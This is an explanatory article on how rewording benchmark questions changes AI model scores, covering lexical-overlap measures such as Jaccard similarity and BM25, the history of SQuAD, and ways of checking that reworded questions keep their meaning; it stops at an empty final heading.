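# How rephrasing benchmark questions changes model scores, and how to measure the effect

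## Why benchmark authors rephrase questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. For many benchmark questions, the writer picks a fact from a document, such as an encyclopedia paragraph or a manual, and writes a question that the fact answers. That document is the question's source text. Some benchmarks give the model the source text along with the question. In others, the model has to find the text in a large collection or answer from what it learned in training.

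People who write a question with a passage in view tend to reuse the passage's words. Benchmark authors often reword their questions before running any model on them, partly to stop models from finding the answer by matching words in the question to words in the passage. They also want the questions to differ from copies that may be in a model's training data, and some want them to sound like what a real user would type. Rewording can itself raise or lower scores, and measuring by how much requires running the models on both the original set (the questions as first written) and the rephrased set (the same questions reworded, with the same correct answers).

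### Questions written with the passage in view

The standard historical example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, to write up to five questions on each. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph and highlighted the answer to each question in the text. This produced 107,785 questions, all written by people who were looking at the answers.

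Rajpurkar and colleagues expected workers to copy wording from the paragraphs into their questions. They reminded workers at every paragraph to "avoid using the same words/phrases as in the paragraph" and disabled copy and paste in the interface. These measures only partly worked. One question in the dataset reads "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and the sentence that answers it reads "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." Six of the question's eight words occur in that sentence, in the same order. A program can answer the question without information about what "thronged" means or who Luther was, by finding the sentence with the longest matching run of words and returning whatever stands in the place of "who". The share of a question's words that also occur in its source text is called its lexical overlap, and here it is at least 75%.

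Most SQuAD questions can't be answered by word matching alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried a baseline that found the sentence sharing the most words and word pairs with the question, then picked a phrase from it. It scored 20% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. A simple trained model reached 51.0% and people 86.8%. So word matching could help a program find the right sentence without determining which phrase in it was the answer. More worryingly, the trained model did worse as the grammatical structure of the question moved away from that of the answer sentence, while people did not.

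Later benchmark authors took a harsher view. In *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions on long stories and articles, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work showing that models can answer many SQuAD questions by exploiting shared words. They filtered questions rather than rewording them, by giving people 40 seconds with the article, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and 5 more to choose an answer. The questions that most of these readers got wrong became the hard half of the benchmark. They also tested one version of the shortcut and found that always picking the option with the most words in common with the article was correct 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

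*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives some evidence of how much shared words help models on SQuAD, but it can't isolate the effect of wording. The study kept SQuAD's procedure but made workers write questions until a model got one wrong, and did this with three successively stronger models. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and between 2.0 and 2.2 in the new questions, and questions with less overlap were harder for all three models. However, the workers wrote different questions rather than rephrasing SQuAD's, and they had every reason to make them hard in any way they could. The new questions also called for more background knowledge and more steps of inference. People found them harder too, with human F1 falling from 78.5% on the questions written against the weakest model to 73.7% on those written against the strongest.

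### The same argument in educational testing

Researchers who write tests for students had worked on this problem decades earlier. In 1972 the educational psychologist Richard C. Anderson opened an article by complaining that his field had not yet learned to build tests with a clear and consistent definition of what they count. He wanted procedures for writing questions that determine whether a person has understood a lesson. He is associated with the recommendation that such questions should paraphrase the lesson, because a student can answer a question that repeats its wording without understanding it.

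In *Reading Retention as a Function of Method for Generating Interspersed Questions*, a report for the US Navy, Wolfe (1977) says that if a question is a sentence from the text with words left out, a reader can fill the gaps "with no semantic or syntactic processing". Wolfe had also written a program that turned sentences into questions by simple grammatical changes. From a passage about a fictitious tribe, it produced "What is each clan ruled by?" A student who remembers the original sentence's wording can answer correctly without knowing what "clan" means.

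Experiments on reading gave evidence that the wording of questions affects scores. Anderson and Biddle (1975), in *On asking people questions about what they are reading*, report that in all their experiments people scored significantly higher on verbatim questions than on paraphrased ones when questioned right after reading. Over the following week, the verbatim scores fell further than the paraphrase scores. They thought the most likely explanation was that readers hold two kinds of memory, a short-lived one close to the surface of the text and a more lasting one for its meaning. *Retention of Text Information*, which covers two experiments with 662 high school students, likewise describes consistently much higher scores on the verbatim forms of its quizzes and tests.

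Students who did better on verbatim questions than on paraphrased ones may still have understood, because the paraphrase may have contained a less familiar word or asked for something slightly different. Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979) partly addressed this problem in *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*. Children read a short text and then judged whether test sentences meant the same as something in it. Some test sentences repeated the original, some were paraphrases with as many words changed as possible, some changed a single word to alter the meaning, and the rest were on the same general theme but unrelated to any sentence in the text. A child who only matched words would reject the paraphrases and accept the sentences with one word changed, so this strategy can be identified from the pattern of errors.

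The advice to paraphrase became routine. In *The Development and Evaluation of a Self-Questioning Study Technique*, Andre and Anderson (1978; a different Anderson, Thomas H.) wrote main-idea questions that generally repeated none of the passage's nouns, verbs or modifiers. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked 31 rules for test writers against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. The third rule is to paraphrase the textbook's language so that the item does not test simple recall.

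The parallel with machines is loose, because these students answered from memory, while a model taking SQuAD has the paragraph in its input. But in both cases, a right answer is poor evidence of comprehension if shared words are enough to produce it.

### SelQA's rewording task

Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi (2016) made rewording a separate step in building SelQA, a benchmark that tests whether a system can pick out the sentence that answers a question. In the first task, a crowdworker wrote a question about a section of a Wikipedia article. In the second, the sentences that answered that question were crossed out, and a worker wrote another question from the rest. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, but Jurczyk and colleagues still expected them to borrow from the text. So a third task showed workers the questions and the sentences that answered them, and told them to paraphrase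 the questions "using different terms". The stated purpose was to make the benchmark measure reading comprehension rather than skill at spotting words that occur together.

One of their examples comes from an article on the television series *Criminal Minds*. The original question was "How was the premiere reviewed?", and the answer sentence begins by saying that the premiere episode "was met with mixed reviews". The paraphrase was "How were the initial reviews?" Three of the five words in the original occur in the answer sentence, compared with two of the five in the paraphrase. The drop across the whole benchmark was smaller. On average, about 45% of a question's words appeared in its answer before the rewording and 38% after it. Jurczyk and colleagues call the task effective, though most of the overlap remained. Each job took 41 seconds and cost eight cents.

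In a later step of the same project, Jurczyk and colleagues ran all 7,904 questions, half of them paraphrases, through an ordinary search engine that held 8,481 article sections. The engine placed the right section among its top five results for 83% of the questions, which gives an idea of how well word matching still worked. The researchers sent the other 1,338 questions back to workers, because people might also be unable to match those questions to a section. For example, "How were the initial reviews?" does not name the show, so workers changed it to "How were the initial reviews in Criminal Minds?"

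### Training data and real users

The second reason for rephrasing is contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Most benchmarks are public, and their questions circulate on websites and in papers, often with the answers attached. Developers of language models collect training text from the same places. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Benchmark authors reword questions in the hope that the new wording will not prompt the model to recall the answer, but how well this works has to be tested.

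For this purpose, the new wording has to differ from the published question, but its similarity to the passage doesn't matter. "To hear Luther speak, who went to Wittenberg?" uses exactly the eight words of the SQuAD question. A search of the training data for the original string would miss it, but its lexical overlap with the passage is unchanged. "Which people travelled to the Saxon town to listen to the reformer?" shares only the word "to" with the answer sentence, but it also requires the model to know that Wittenberg is in Saxony and that Luther was a reformer. If a model fails on this version, the cause could equally be the missing shortcut or the extra knowledge required.

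Benchmark authors who want to imitate real users may need to keep some of the words a question shares with its source text, since removing all of them may produce questions that no user would ask. People who type a question into a search engine have not read the passage that will answer it, and Jurczyk and colleagues concede that such questions are more natural than their own, though most researchers cannot get access to search logs. They compared SelQA with WikiQA, a benchmark built from Bing queries, and reported about 11 points less overlap in WikiQA. However, their measure also counts how much of the answer appears in the question, and WikiQA's answers are much longer relative to its questions. The share of the question's words that occur in the answer is nearly the same in both: 39.3% for the Bing queries, 40.5% for SelQA as a whole and 38.0% for its paraphrases. Some of this may be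 due to selection, since WikiQA contains only sections that users clicked on, and a search engine is more likely to offer pages that share words with the query. Even so, real users evidently repeat many of the words in the text they are looking for, as when someone who wants to know about *Criminal Minds* types "Criminal Minds".

### What would the model have scored otherwise?

To measure how rewording changes a model's score, researchers have to run the model on both the original and the reworded questions. If a benchmark contains only reworded questions and a model scores 74% on it, we can't tell from that score how the model would have done on the originals. We also can't tell by comparing the score with one from another benchmark whose questions share more words with their sources. SelQA could be used for this test because it has 3,954 original questions and 3,950 paraphrases.

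Rephrasing questions can change models' scores with or without changing their ranking. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, model A answers 800 correctly in the original wording and 740 after rephrasing, while model B goes from 780 to 760. A's score falls by six percentage points, which matters to anyone who quotes it as a measure of what the model can do. B's score falls by only two points, so the ranking reverses, and A goes from leading by two points to trailing by two. If both models had lost six points, the ranking would have stayed the same, and the drop wouldn't have mattered to a buyer choosing between them.

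Model C gets 700 questions right on both versions. Rephrasing may have had no effect on C, or C may have lost 90 questions that it used to get right and gained 90 that it used to get wrong. A question that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in the other is a flip, and flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. With 180 flips, C's result depends on the wording for almost a fifth of the benchmark, even though its score and perhaps its rank stay the same. Finding flips requires the model's answers to both versions, matched question by question, because the two published averages don't show them.

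## Measuring how much wording a question shares with its source

Definitions of lexical overlap differ mainly in which words they count and how much of the source text they compare with the question. They can give very different figures for the same question. The following invented example illustrates them all.

- Source: "The treaty was signed in Lisbon after eleven months of negotiation."
- Original question: "In which city was the treaty signed after eleven months of negotiation?"
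- Rephrased question: "Where did the parties conclude their agreement when nearly a year of talks ended?"

### Counting shared words

The simplest measure divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, write it as

overlap = |Q ∩ C| / |Q|

where Q stands for the words of the question and C for the words of the context, meaning the passage that the model receives. Ten of the twelve words in the original treaty question occur in the source, all except "which" and "city", so its overlap is 10/12, or 0.83. The rephrased question has 14 words and shares only "the" and "of", which gives 2/14, or 0.14.

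Those two remaining words are stop words, which occur in almost any text. Shinoda and colleagues count them because they can help a model find the answer. Many other researchers drop them and compare only content words. Five of the original question's six content words (city, treaty, signed, eleven, months, negotiation) occur in the source, but none of the rephrased question's seven do, so overlap by this measure falls from 5/6 to 0/7.

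Smaller decisions, such as whether to count punctuation, also change the overlap score. Shinoda and colleagues give an overlap of 5/8 (0.62) for the seven-word question "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" because they count the question mark as an eighth item. Without it, the overlap would be 5/7 (0.71).

A stricter reading of "same word" would treat "sign" and "signed" as different. To avoid this in their set of reading questions, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compare lemmas, the forms under which a dictionary lists words, and leave out function words (articles, prepositions and the like) and proper names. Their measure is the overlap coefficient:

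overlap coefficient = |Q ∩ C| / min(|Q|, |C|)

The denominator is the size of the shorter text, which is usually the question. In the treaty example it is the source, which has five content lemmas without "Lisbon". All five occur in the original question, so the coefficient is 5/5, even though "city" in the question has no match. A third variant, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific literature, uses it after removing stop words and cutting off word endings. With every word counted, the treaty questions score 10/13 and 2/23. The drawback of Jaccard similarity is that it falls as the passage gets longer, even if the passage still contains every word of the question.

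Counting lemmas instead of exact word forms usually changes the overlap figure only a little in English but can change it a lot in languages with many word endings. *PolQA* (Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk, 2022) measured overlap both ways on the same Polish questions and passages. On average, 15.5% of a question's words appeared in the passage in the same form, compared with 35.6% when all words were reduced to lemmas. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean benchmarks, likewise ignores particles and endings when it reports overlap. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers counted overlap in the same way.

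### Word order and rare words

All of these measures ignore word order. Bandel and colleagues give the pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which share every word but mean different things. The longest shared word sequence, which Bartolo and colleagues reported for their questions, does depend on order. In the treaty example, it is five words for the original question ("after eleven months of negotiation") and one word for the rephrased question. However, a single added word can shorten the sequence without making the question harder to match to its source. If the original had asked about "eleven long months of negotiation", the longest sequence would have dropped from five words to three.

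A single rare word can also give away the answer. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, discuss a question that asks how many people lived in 2010 in a city "2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station". Only one sentence in the ten passages supplied contains "2010", and that sentence also contains the answer. Matching this one word is therefore enough, although the question seems to require two passages, one to identify the city and another to find its population. Counting shared words would not single out the sentence, because it shares five of the question's 14 different words, and so does the sentence that introduces the Air Force station. Schlegel and colleagues therefore also record whether a word from the question occurs in just one sentence.

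Search researchers have a more general way to handle rare words. They give each word a weight, its inverse document frequency or IDF, which is higher the fewer documents contain it. The version in *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026), a study of search methods for simulation models, is

IDF(w) = log(N / df(w))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and df(w) is the number that contain the word w. Rarity-weighted overlap is then the total weight of the shared words divided by the total weight of all the question's words. Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026), in *FormBench*, a benchmark for searching chemical patents, use a measure of this kind.

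To apply it to the treaty questions, suppose that "the", "of", "in" and "was" occur in every document in a collection, so that their weight, using base-10 logarithms, is 0. Suppose "which" and "after" occur in one document in ten (weight 1), "city", "signed" and "months" in one in a hundred (weight 2), and "treaty", "eleven" and "negotiation" in one in a thousand (weight 3). The question's weights add up to 17 and those of its shared words to 14, so its weighted overlap is 14/17, or 0.82. Replacing "after" with "following", an equally common word, lowers plain overlap from 10/12 to 9/12 and weighted overlap from 14/17 to 13/17. Replacing "treaty" with an equally rare synonym instead lowers plain overlap by the same amount, but weighted overlap falls three times as much, to 11/17.

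| Measure | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words / question words | 10/12 | 2/14 |
| The same, content words only | 5/6 | 0/7 |
| Overlap coefficient, lemmas without names | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Jaccard similarity, all words | 10/13 | 2/23 |
| Longest shared sequence | 5 words | 1 word |
| Rarity-weighted overlap (invented weights) | 14/17 | 0 |

Rarity-weighted overlap is closely related to BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The BM25 score of a document is the sum, over the words of the query, of

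IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants that the researcher sets. The second factor raises the score somewhat when a word is repeated and lowers it for long documents. If a word occurs once in a document of average length, then f = 1 and L = 1, and the factor equals 1. If this holds for every shared word, the BM25 score is the total weight of the shared words, which is 14 for the original treaty question and 0 for the rephrased one. Weighted overlap is therefore a natural measure of how much less a question's wording helps a search engine after rephrasing.

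The quality of the weights depends on the collection used to estimate them. *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026), a study of matching instructions to buttons and other items on a screen, treats each screen as its own collection, with a median of 62 items. Weights estimated from so few texts are coarse, and BM25 and plain Jaccard similarity performed within a few points of each other in that study.

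### Synonyms and names

None of these measures accounts for synonyms. "Agreement" and "talks" count as new words in the rephrased treaty question, although a model that has learned their meanings may easily connect them to "treaty" and "negotiation". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the relevant passage has "villain". BM25 gives no credit for this match, but an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that a search can rank them by similarity of meaning, may place the two expressions close together. So zero overlap means that literal matching can't help, but a model may still find the match easy. Zero overlap also doesn't guarantee that the rephrased question asks for the same thing. For example, "Portugal" would be a fair answer to the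 rephrased treaty question but a wrong answer to the original.

Names cause the opposite problem, because they often can't be reworded. One FormBench query is about colour development in "N,N-bis(p-aminoaryl)amide infrared-sensitive printing compositions". A rewriter can change "colour development" but must keep the chemical's name, or the question becomes a different one. Leaving names out, as Bandel and colleagues do, gives a fairer measure of how thoroughly a question has been reworded, but a worse one of how much word matching can still achieve, since names are often the rarest words in a question and BM25 gives rare words more weight. Benchmark authors who report overlap without names should probably also report it with names.

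### A sentence or a whole document

The treaty example compares each question with one sentence. Most source texts are longer, and a longer text will contain more of a question's words by chance. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) measures this overlap for OneStop, a set of reading questions on paragraphs of about 110 words. On average, 46% of a question's words occurred in the paragraph. The figure was 34% for the part needed for the answer and 28% for the rest of the paragraph. The difference between the two parts was much clearer when only content words were counted, at 29% and 15%. For SQuAD, the same study reports an overlap with the whole paragraph of 53% for all words and 49% for content words.

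The articles in Pang and colleagues' QuALITY benchmark average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). A text of that length contains most common words, so overlap with the whole article is not very informative about any particular answer option. This may partly explain why choosing the option with the highest overlap worked barely better than guessing. For a benchmark with long sources, overlap with the sentence that contains the answer is more informative, if someone has marked that sentence.

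Another approach is to run BM25 and see how often it ranks the right passage first. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports a rate of 22.7% for QASPER, a set of human-written questions on research papers, and treats low rates as proof that questions are far from their sources in wording. This rate takes competing passages into account, which is important, as "2010" in the census example shows. But it can't replace a measure of overlap, because it also depends on what else is in the collection. FormBench has two collections with the same queries and the same correct passages, so the overlap between them is also the same. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right passage near the top of the first ten results, BM25 scored 0.467 when the other passages were selected at random and 0.375 when they came from the same branch of chemistry.

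### Overlap and accuracy in older tests

Several older studies report that models do better on questions with more overlap. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on SQuAD questions and split other SQuAD questions into two groups at an overlap of 0.3. In one set, the smaller version of BERT gave exactly the expected answer to 80.7% of the high-overlap questions and 72.3% of the low-overlap ones, and the larger version scored 87.1% and 78.7%. In a second set, the gaps were much smaller, at 73.2% against 70.9% for the smaller model and 79.3% against 77.9% for the larger. Judging from the overall averages, only several hundred questions in each set, about 5% to 7%, had low overlap, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gaps of about eight points in the first set are too large for chance to explain, but their size evidently depends on which questions are in the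 set.

The relation between word overlap and score is stronger for search engines that match words. In *SPBERTQA* (2022), a study of question answering on medical texts, such methods mostly failed when the question and passage had no words in common, while trained neural models still ranked the right passage first more than half the time. Venugopal and colleagues found the same tendency on FormBench, where BM25 scored 0.192 on the quarter of queries with the least overlap and 0.508 on the quarter with the most.

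Early work on embedding models drew attention to SQuAD because BM25 did unusually well on it. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared BM25 with a search system that learned to match questions and passages as vectors, using the same kind of model to extract the answers in both cases. The learned system did better on three sets of questions from people who did not know the answers. On the set from Google users, it got 33.3% correct, against 26.5% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 won by 33.2% to 20.2%. Lee and colleagues point to "artificially large lexical overlap" in SQuAD, whose question writers had the passage in front of them. Karpukhin and colleagues later built a stronger embedding model, but SQuAD was still the exception. Their model placed a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of the Google questions,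 against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, it did so for only 63.2% of the questions, against 68.8% for BM25.

Overlap is a plausible explanation, but both teams mention another. SQuAD's questions cover only 536 articles, so a system that trains on them learns from a very narrow selection of Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues' figures suggest this matters. BM25 led by 13 points on the test questions, which come from other articles, but by only 1.6 on held-out questions from SQuAD's training set, which share articles with the questions used for training. Workers wrote both sets in the same way, so a difference in overlap is unlikely to explain the change. The narrow training data can't be the only cause either, since a version of Karpukhin and colleagues' model trained on four other question sets but not SQuAD did even worse on SQuAD, at 51.6%. But that version had also never trained on questions written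 in SQuAD's style.

### Why these correlations don't give the effect of rephrasing

Because high-overlap and low-overlap questions are different questions, they may differ in more than their wording. Shinoda and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-overlap questions tended to require reasoning. One of their low-overlap examples is a question about the year in which workers at a Chinese factory killed themselves. The passage reports several deaths in 2010 and one in 2009, and BERT answered 2009. Even if the question had used more of the passage's words, BERT would still have had to choose between the two years.

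In *Beat the AI*, less overlap also went with lower scores, but the questions differed from those in SQuAD in other ways. Bartolo and colleagues counted fewer questions with "when" and "how" and more with "which", "where" and "why". Fewer of the answers were dates, names or numbers, which models are good at picking out, and the average answer was longer. Any of these differences could lower scores even if the overlap had stayed the same.

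The gap of 8.4 points for the smaller BERT model is the sum of two parts. The first is how much the score on the high-overlap questions would fall if someone reworded them to have low overlap. The second is the difference between that reworded score and the score on the questions that had low overlap from the start. Suppose the model, which scored 80.7% on the high-overlap questions, would score 78.0% on them after rewording. Then rewording lowers the score by 2.7 points, and the other 5.7 come from other differences between the two groups of questions. If the model would score only 70.0%, rewording lowers the score by 10.7 points, and the gap understates the effect of rewording because the low-overlap questions were otherwise slightly easier. The published figures fit both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to reword the high-overlap questions and run the model again, as Venugopal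 and colleagues did with 1,500 of FormBench's queries.

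## Writing rephrased questions and checking that they still ask the same thing

People who reword benchmark questions usually start by deciding which parts of a question must not change. They reword the rest, measure the new question's overlap with the source text, and try again if the overlap is still above their target. Then they check the meaning and keep, correct or discard the new question. A rewording preserves the meaning if it asks for the same thing, gives the same information and has the same correct answer. Language models now do much of the rewording, so thousands of new questions cost little to produce. Careful checking costs much more, and researchers often limit it to a sample or leave it to another model.

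### What has to stay fixed

A rephrased question has to keep the same correct answer and every detail that determines it. In a mathematics problem, those details are the numbers, formulas and units. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the rewriting model to copy all numbers and formulas exactly and not to add or remove any constraint, entity or unit. Questions about events depend more on names and dates. For *QO-BENCH*, a benchmark of questions about company news, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model copy every date, role, event type and stock symbol word for word. The model also had to preserve conditions such as "distinct" and "both ... and", because dropping one can change which companies belong in the answer.

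A model that rewrites multiple-choice questions needs the answer options in its prompt, even if it isn't supposed to change them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives an example from an opinion survey, where the options are fixed but none is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the incomplete opening of one survey question, misinterpreted it and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with the original options. When the prompt included the options, the new versions fitted them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rewords each question five times but keeps the options in their original order, so that only the wording of the question differs. Its prompt tells the model to avoid negations, which can easily reverse a question's meaning.

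### Four kinds of rewording

The SQuAD question about Luther shows how the main kinds of rewording differ. The last column of the table counts the content words that also occur in the answer sentence, "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak."

| Kind of rewording | Example | Shared content words |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak? | 4 of 5 |
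| Synonym substitution | Who travelled to Wittenberg to listen to Luther talk? | 2 of 5 |
| Change of sentence structure | To hear Luther speak, who went to Wittenberg? | 4 of 5 |
| Free rewriting | Which people came to Wittenberg for speeches by Luther? | 2 of 5 |
| Rewriting to a target of at most 1 in 5 | Which people travelled to the Saxon town to listen to the reformer? | 0 of 6 |

Synonym substitution replaces individual words and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 do this for three benchmarks and list all its replacements. A person can check such a list for damaged terms without comparing whole questions. However, they also reworded the answer options and, in SQuAD, the passages except for the answers. The overlap between a question and its passage could therefore have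 decreased, increased or stayed the same, so the study can't isolate the effect of lower overlap.

To change sentence structure, Kostić and colleagues used a program that identifies the subject, object and clauses of each sentence. They then applied fixed rules to determine which changes were possible. For example, an active sentence needs a direct object before it can be made passive. Llama 3.3 made the change and left subordinate clauses alone. Zhang and colleagues also asked for a new sentence structure rather than new words. This kind of rephrasing is less likely to damage technical terms, but it does little to reduce overlap.

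In free rewriting, the model may change both words and structure, and the result can range from a light edit to a new story. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tried to control this by giving the rewriting model a target similarity score. A score of 0.8 meant that only words should differ, 0.6 meant that much of the sentence structure should differ as well, and 0.2 allowed the model to add misleading statements. The study used 0.6 throughout, but this score was only an instruction to the model, and the paper lists poor control over the rewriting among its limitations.

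Researchers who want to reduce overlap by a specific amount have to measure it after each rewrite. Venugopal and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their patent queries in up to three rounds, after a model from a different company had written the originals. They kept a single rewrite made without a target for comparison, then set targets of 75% and 50% of each query's original rarity-weighted overlap. Average overlap fell from 0.687 to 0.264, or 38% of the original value, which is well below the 50% target.

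An overlap target encourages the wrong changes, because the quickest way to lower rarity-weighted overlap is to replace the most specific terms, which should usually stay. In the last question in the table, replacing both names meets the target but means that answering requires extra knowledge. Discarding questions that can't reach the target would mainly remove those full of names and technical terms, so it seems better to keep these questions and report their actual overlap.

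### Checking the meaning

The easiest check is to have a program compare the parts of the question that should stay the same in both versions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, the program checks that both versions contain the same numbers, each the same number of times, and repeats the prompt until they do. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check for the words they wanted to preserve and also screened all 90 rewritten questions by hand.

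A check of this kind can cover every question, but it can't detect changes in how the preserved parts relate to each other. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks which firms had a change of CEO "within 30 days of" announcing a merger or acquisition. If a rewriter wrote "in the 30 days after" instead, the number and both events would stay the same, but firms that changed their CEO shortly before the announcement would no longer count. A program that compares numbers can also reject a good rewording, such as "half an hour" for "30 minutes".

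*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the answer stays the same. Its tool, BenchDrift, produces many versions of each problem and passes them to a second language model, the validator, which must judge whether a reader who sees only the new version would reach the same answer. The validator should accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes" but reject "72 hours" for "8 days", which is 192 hours. BenchDrift discards the rejected versions before testing any model.

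This is a sensible question, since a changed answer would make the scoring wrong. But the validator can make mistakes, and Thakur and colleagues have not compared its judgements with human ones. They repeated the study with other models as the validator, and the results changed only a little. As they point out, this shows only that the models agree with each other.

One of their published examples shows why human checks would help. The original problem says that one book is 31 mm thick and a second is 50 mm, describes the thickness of two more books relative to these, and asks for the total, which is 188 mm. One rewording breaks the problem into smaller questions, beginning with how much thinner the third book is than the second. The published extract of this rewording contains no measurements, and the model Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. The measurements may have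 been in parts that the extract leaves out. If they weren't, Phi-4 was right and the validator was wrong to accept the rewording. Models also lost the largest share of their correct answers on this kind of rewording, so a few faulty versions could affect the results.

A model can also compare the two questions directly. The judge in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) checks whether they are interchangeable, carry the same assumptions and contain the same constraints. This is stricter than asking about the answer, and should catch the change from "within 30 days of" to "in the 30 days after" even if the list of firms stayed the same. However, a judge that sees both versions may use the original to interpret a vague rewording, which a model taking the test can't do, so the two checks work best together.

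### Adding human annotators

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and three human experts to check altered questions. GPT-5 judged that the change had damaged information needed for the answer in only five of 2,400 questions. In one type of failure, splitting the words of a phrase such as "greater than" disturbed the logic of the question. The experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

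These results don't show how reliable the judge is on paraphrases, because they come from questions with typos, deleted function words, and joined or split words. The judge also found a problem in only one question in 480, or 0.2%. If the sample was typical, nearly all of the 6% of cases in which the judge and the experts disagreed must be questions that the experts considered damaged and the judge did not. The experts would then put the share of damaged questions closer to 6% than to 0.2%.

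For paraphrases, Romanou and colleagues used a separate scale from 1 to 5. Three annotators rated them, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers had mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure that the annotators would give low ratings when necessary. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, rated them too and matched the rounded human average 83% of the time. But agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything gets a high score, and the correlation between the human and GPT-4o rankings was only moderate, at 0.45. A good rating doesn't guarantee that the correct answer is the same, because a fluent paraphrase may differ from the original in the one word that determines the answer.

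Annotators judge paraphrases more consistently if they know which differences matter. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of sentences reworded in several languages, gave native speakers a list of changes that alter meaning, such as flipped negations, different numbers or names, reversed comparisons, and swapped subjects and objects. It also told them not to reject a paraphrase merely for its style or word order. Some cases remain a matter of opinion, and *Say It Another Way* (2025) includes examples on which its annotators could not agree.

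### Ladder of necessities and other failures

Rephrasing can easily damage technical terms because many of them consist of ordinary words. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on 57 subjects, asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's view that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. Kostić and colleagues' synonym substitution changed it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed two wrong options, "Goal-setting" and "Expectancy-value", to "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit". The prompt had told the model to preserve technical terms, and the paper presents the result as an example of a meaning-preserving change.

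"Ladder of necessities" is still the best of the four options, so a validator that checks only whether the answer is still correct could accept the rephrased question. But the original question tests whether someone knows the name of a theory, while the new one also requires them to recognise that name after its words have been replaced with synonyms. Kostić and colleagues found that synonym substitution lowered MMLU scores much more than changes of sentence structure did, and they conclude that models rely on surface patterns of words. Damaged terms like this one could explain part of the difference, but the paper describes no separate check of meaning that would show how common they are.

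A rewording can also lose precision. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports an example from the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?" The option "wind direction and amount of erosion" became "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but both annotators noticed that the new option no longer consists of two terms. The option was presumably wrong, since erosion is not weather, so a model could now correctly rule it out by its form alone. The annotators checked 20 paraphrases per language, and a sample of that size has only about a one in three chance of including a fault that affects one paraphrase in 50.

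In another BenchDrift example, apples cost $3 and oranges $5, and the question is how much John spends on four apples and two oranges. One rewording presents this as a programming task and supplies the formula: multiply each price by the quantity and add the results. The answer is still $22, but the model no longer has to work out which calculation to do. (Even so, Qwen3-8B got this version wrong after answering a plain rephrasing correctly.) Li and colleagues' standards for PertEval would exclude this rewording because they require a person's reasoning to stay the same as well as the answer.

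Sometimes the new wording allows a second answer, as "Portugal" did in the treaty example. The second answer is less obvious in one version of BenchDrift's book problem, where the second book becomes "the next book" and the third becomes "the following book", which is "5 mm less thick than the next book". The third book is meant to be 45 mm thick, but a reader could take "the next book" to mean the fourth book. In the original, the fourth book is twice as thick as the first, or 62 mm. If that is still true, this reading makes the third book 57 mm thick and the total 200 mm instead of 188 mm. Phi-4 chose the intended reading, but a model that chose the other would be marked wrong because the answer key contains only one number.

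### Discarding questions because models fail them

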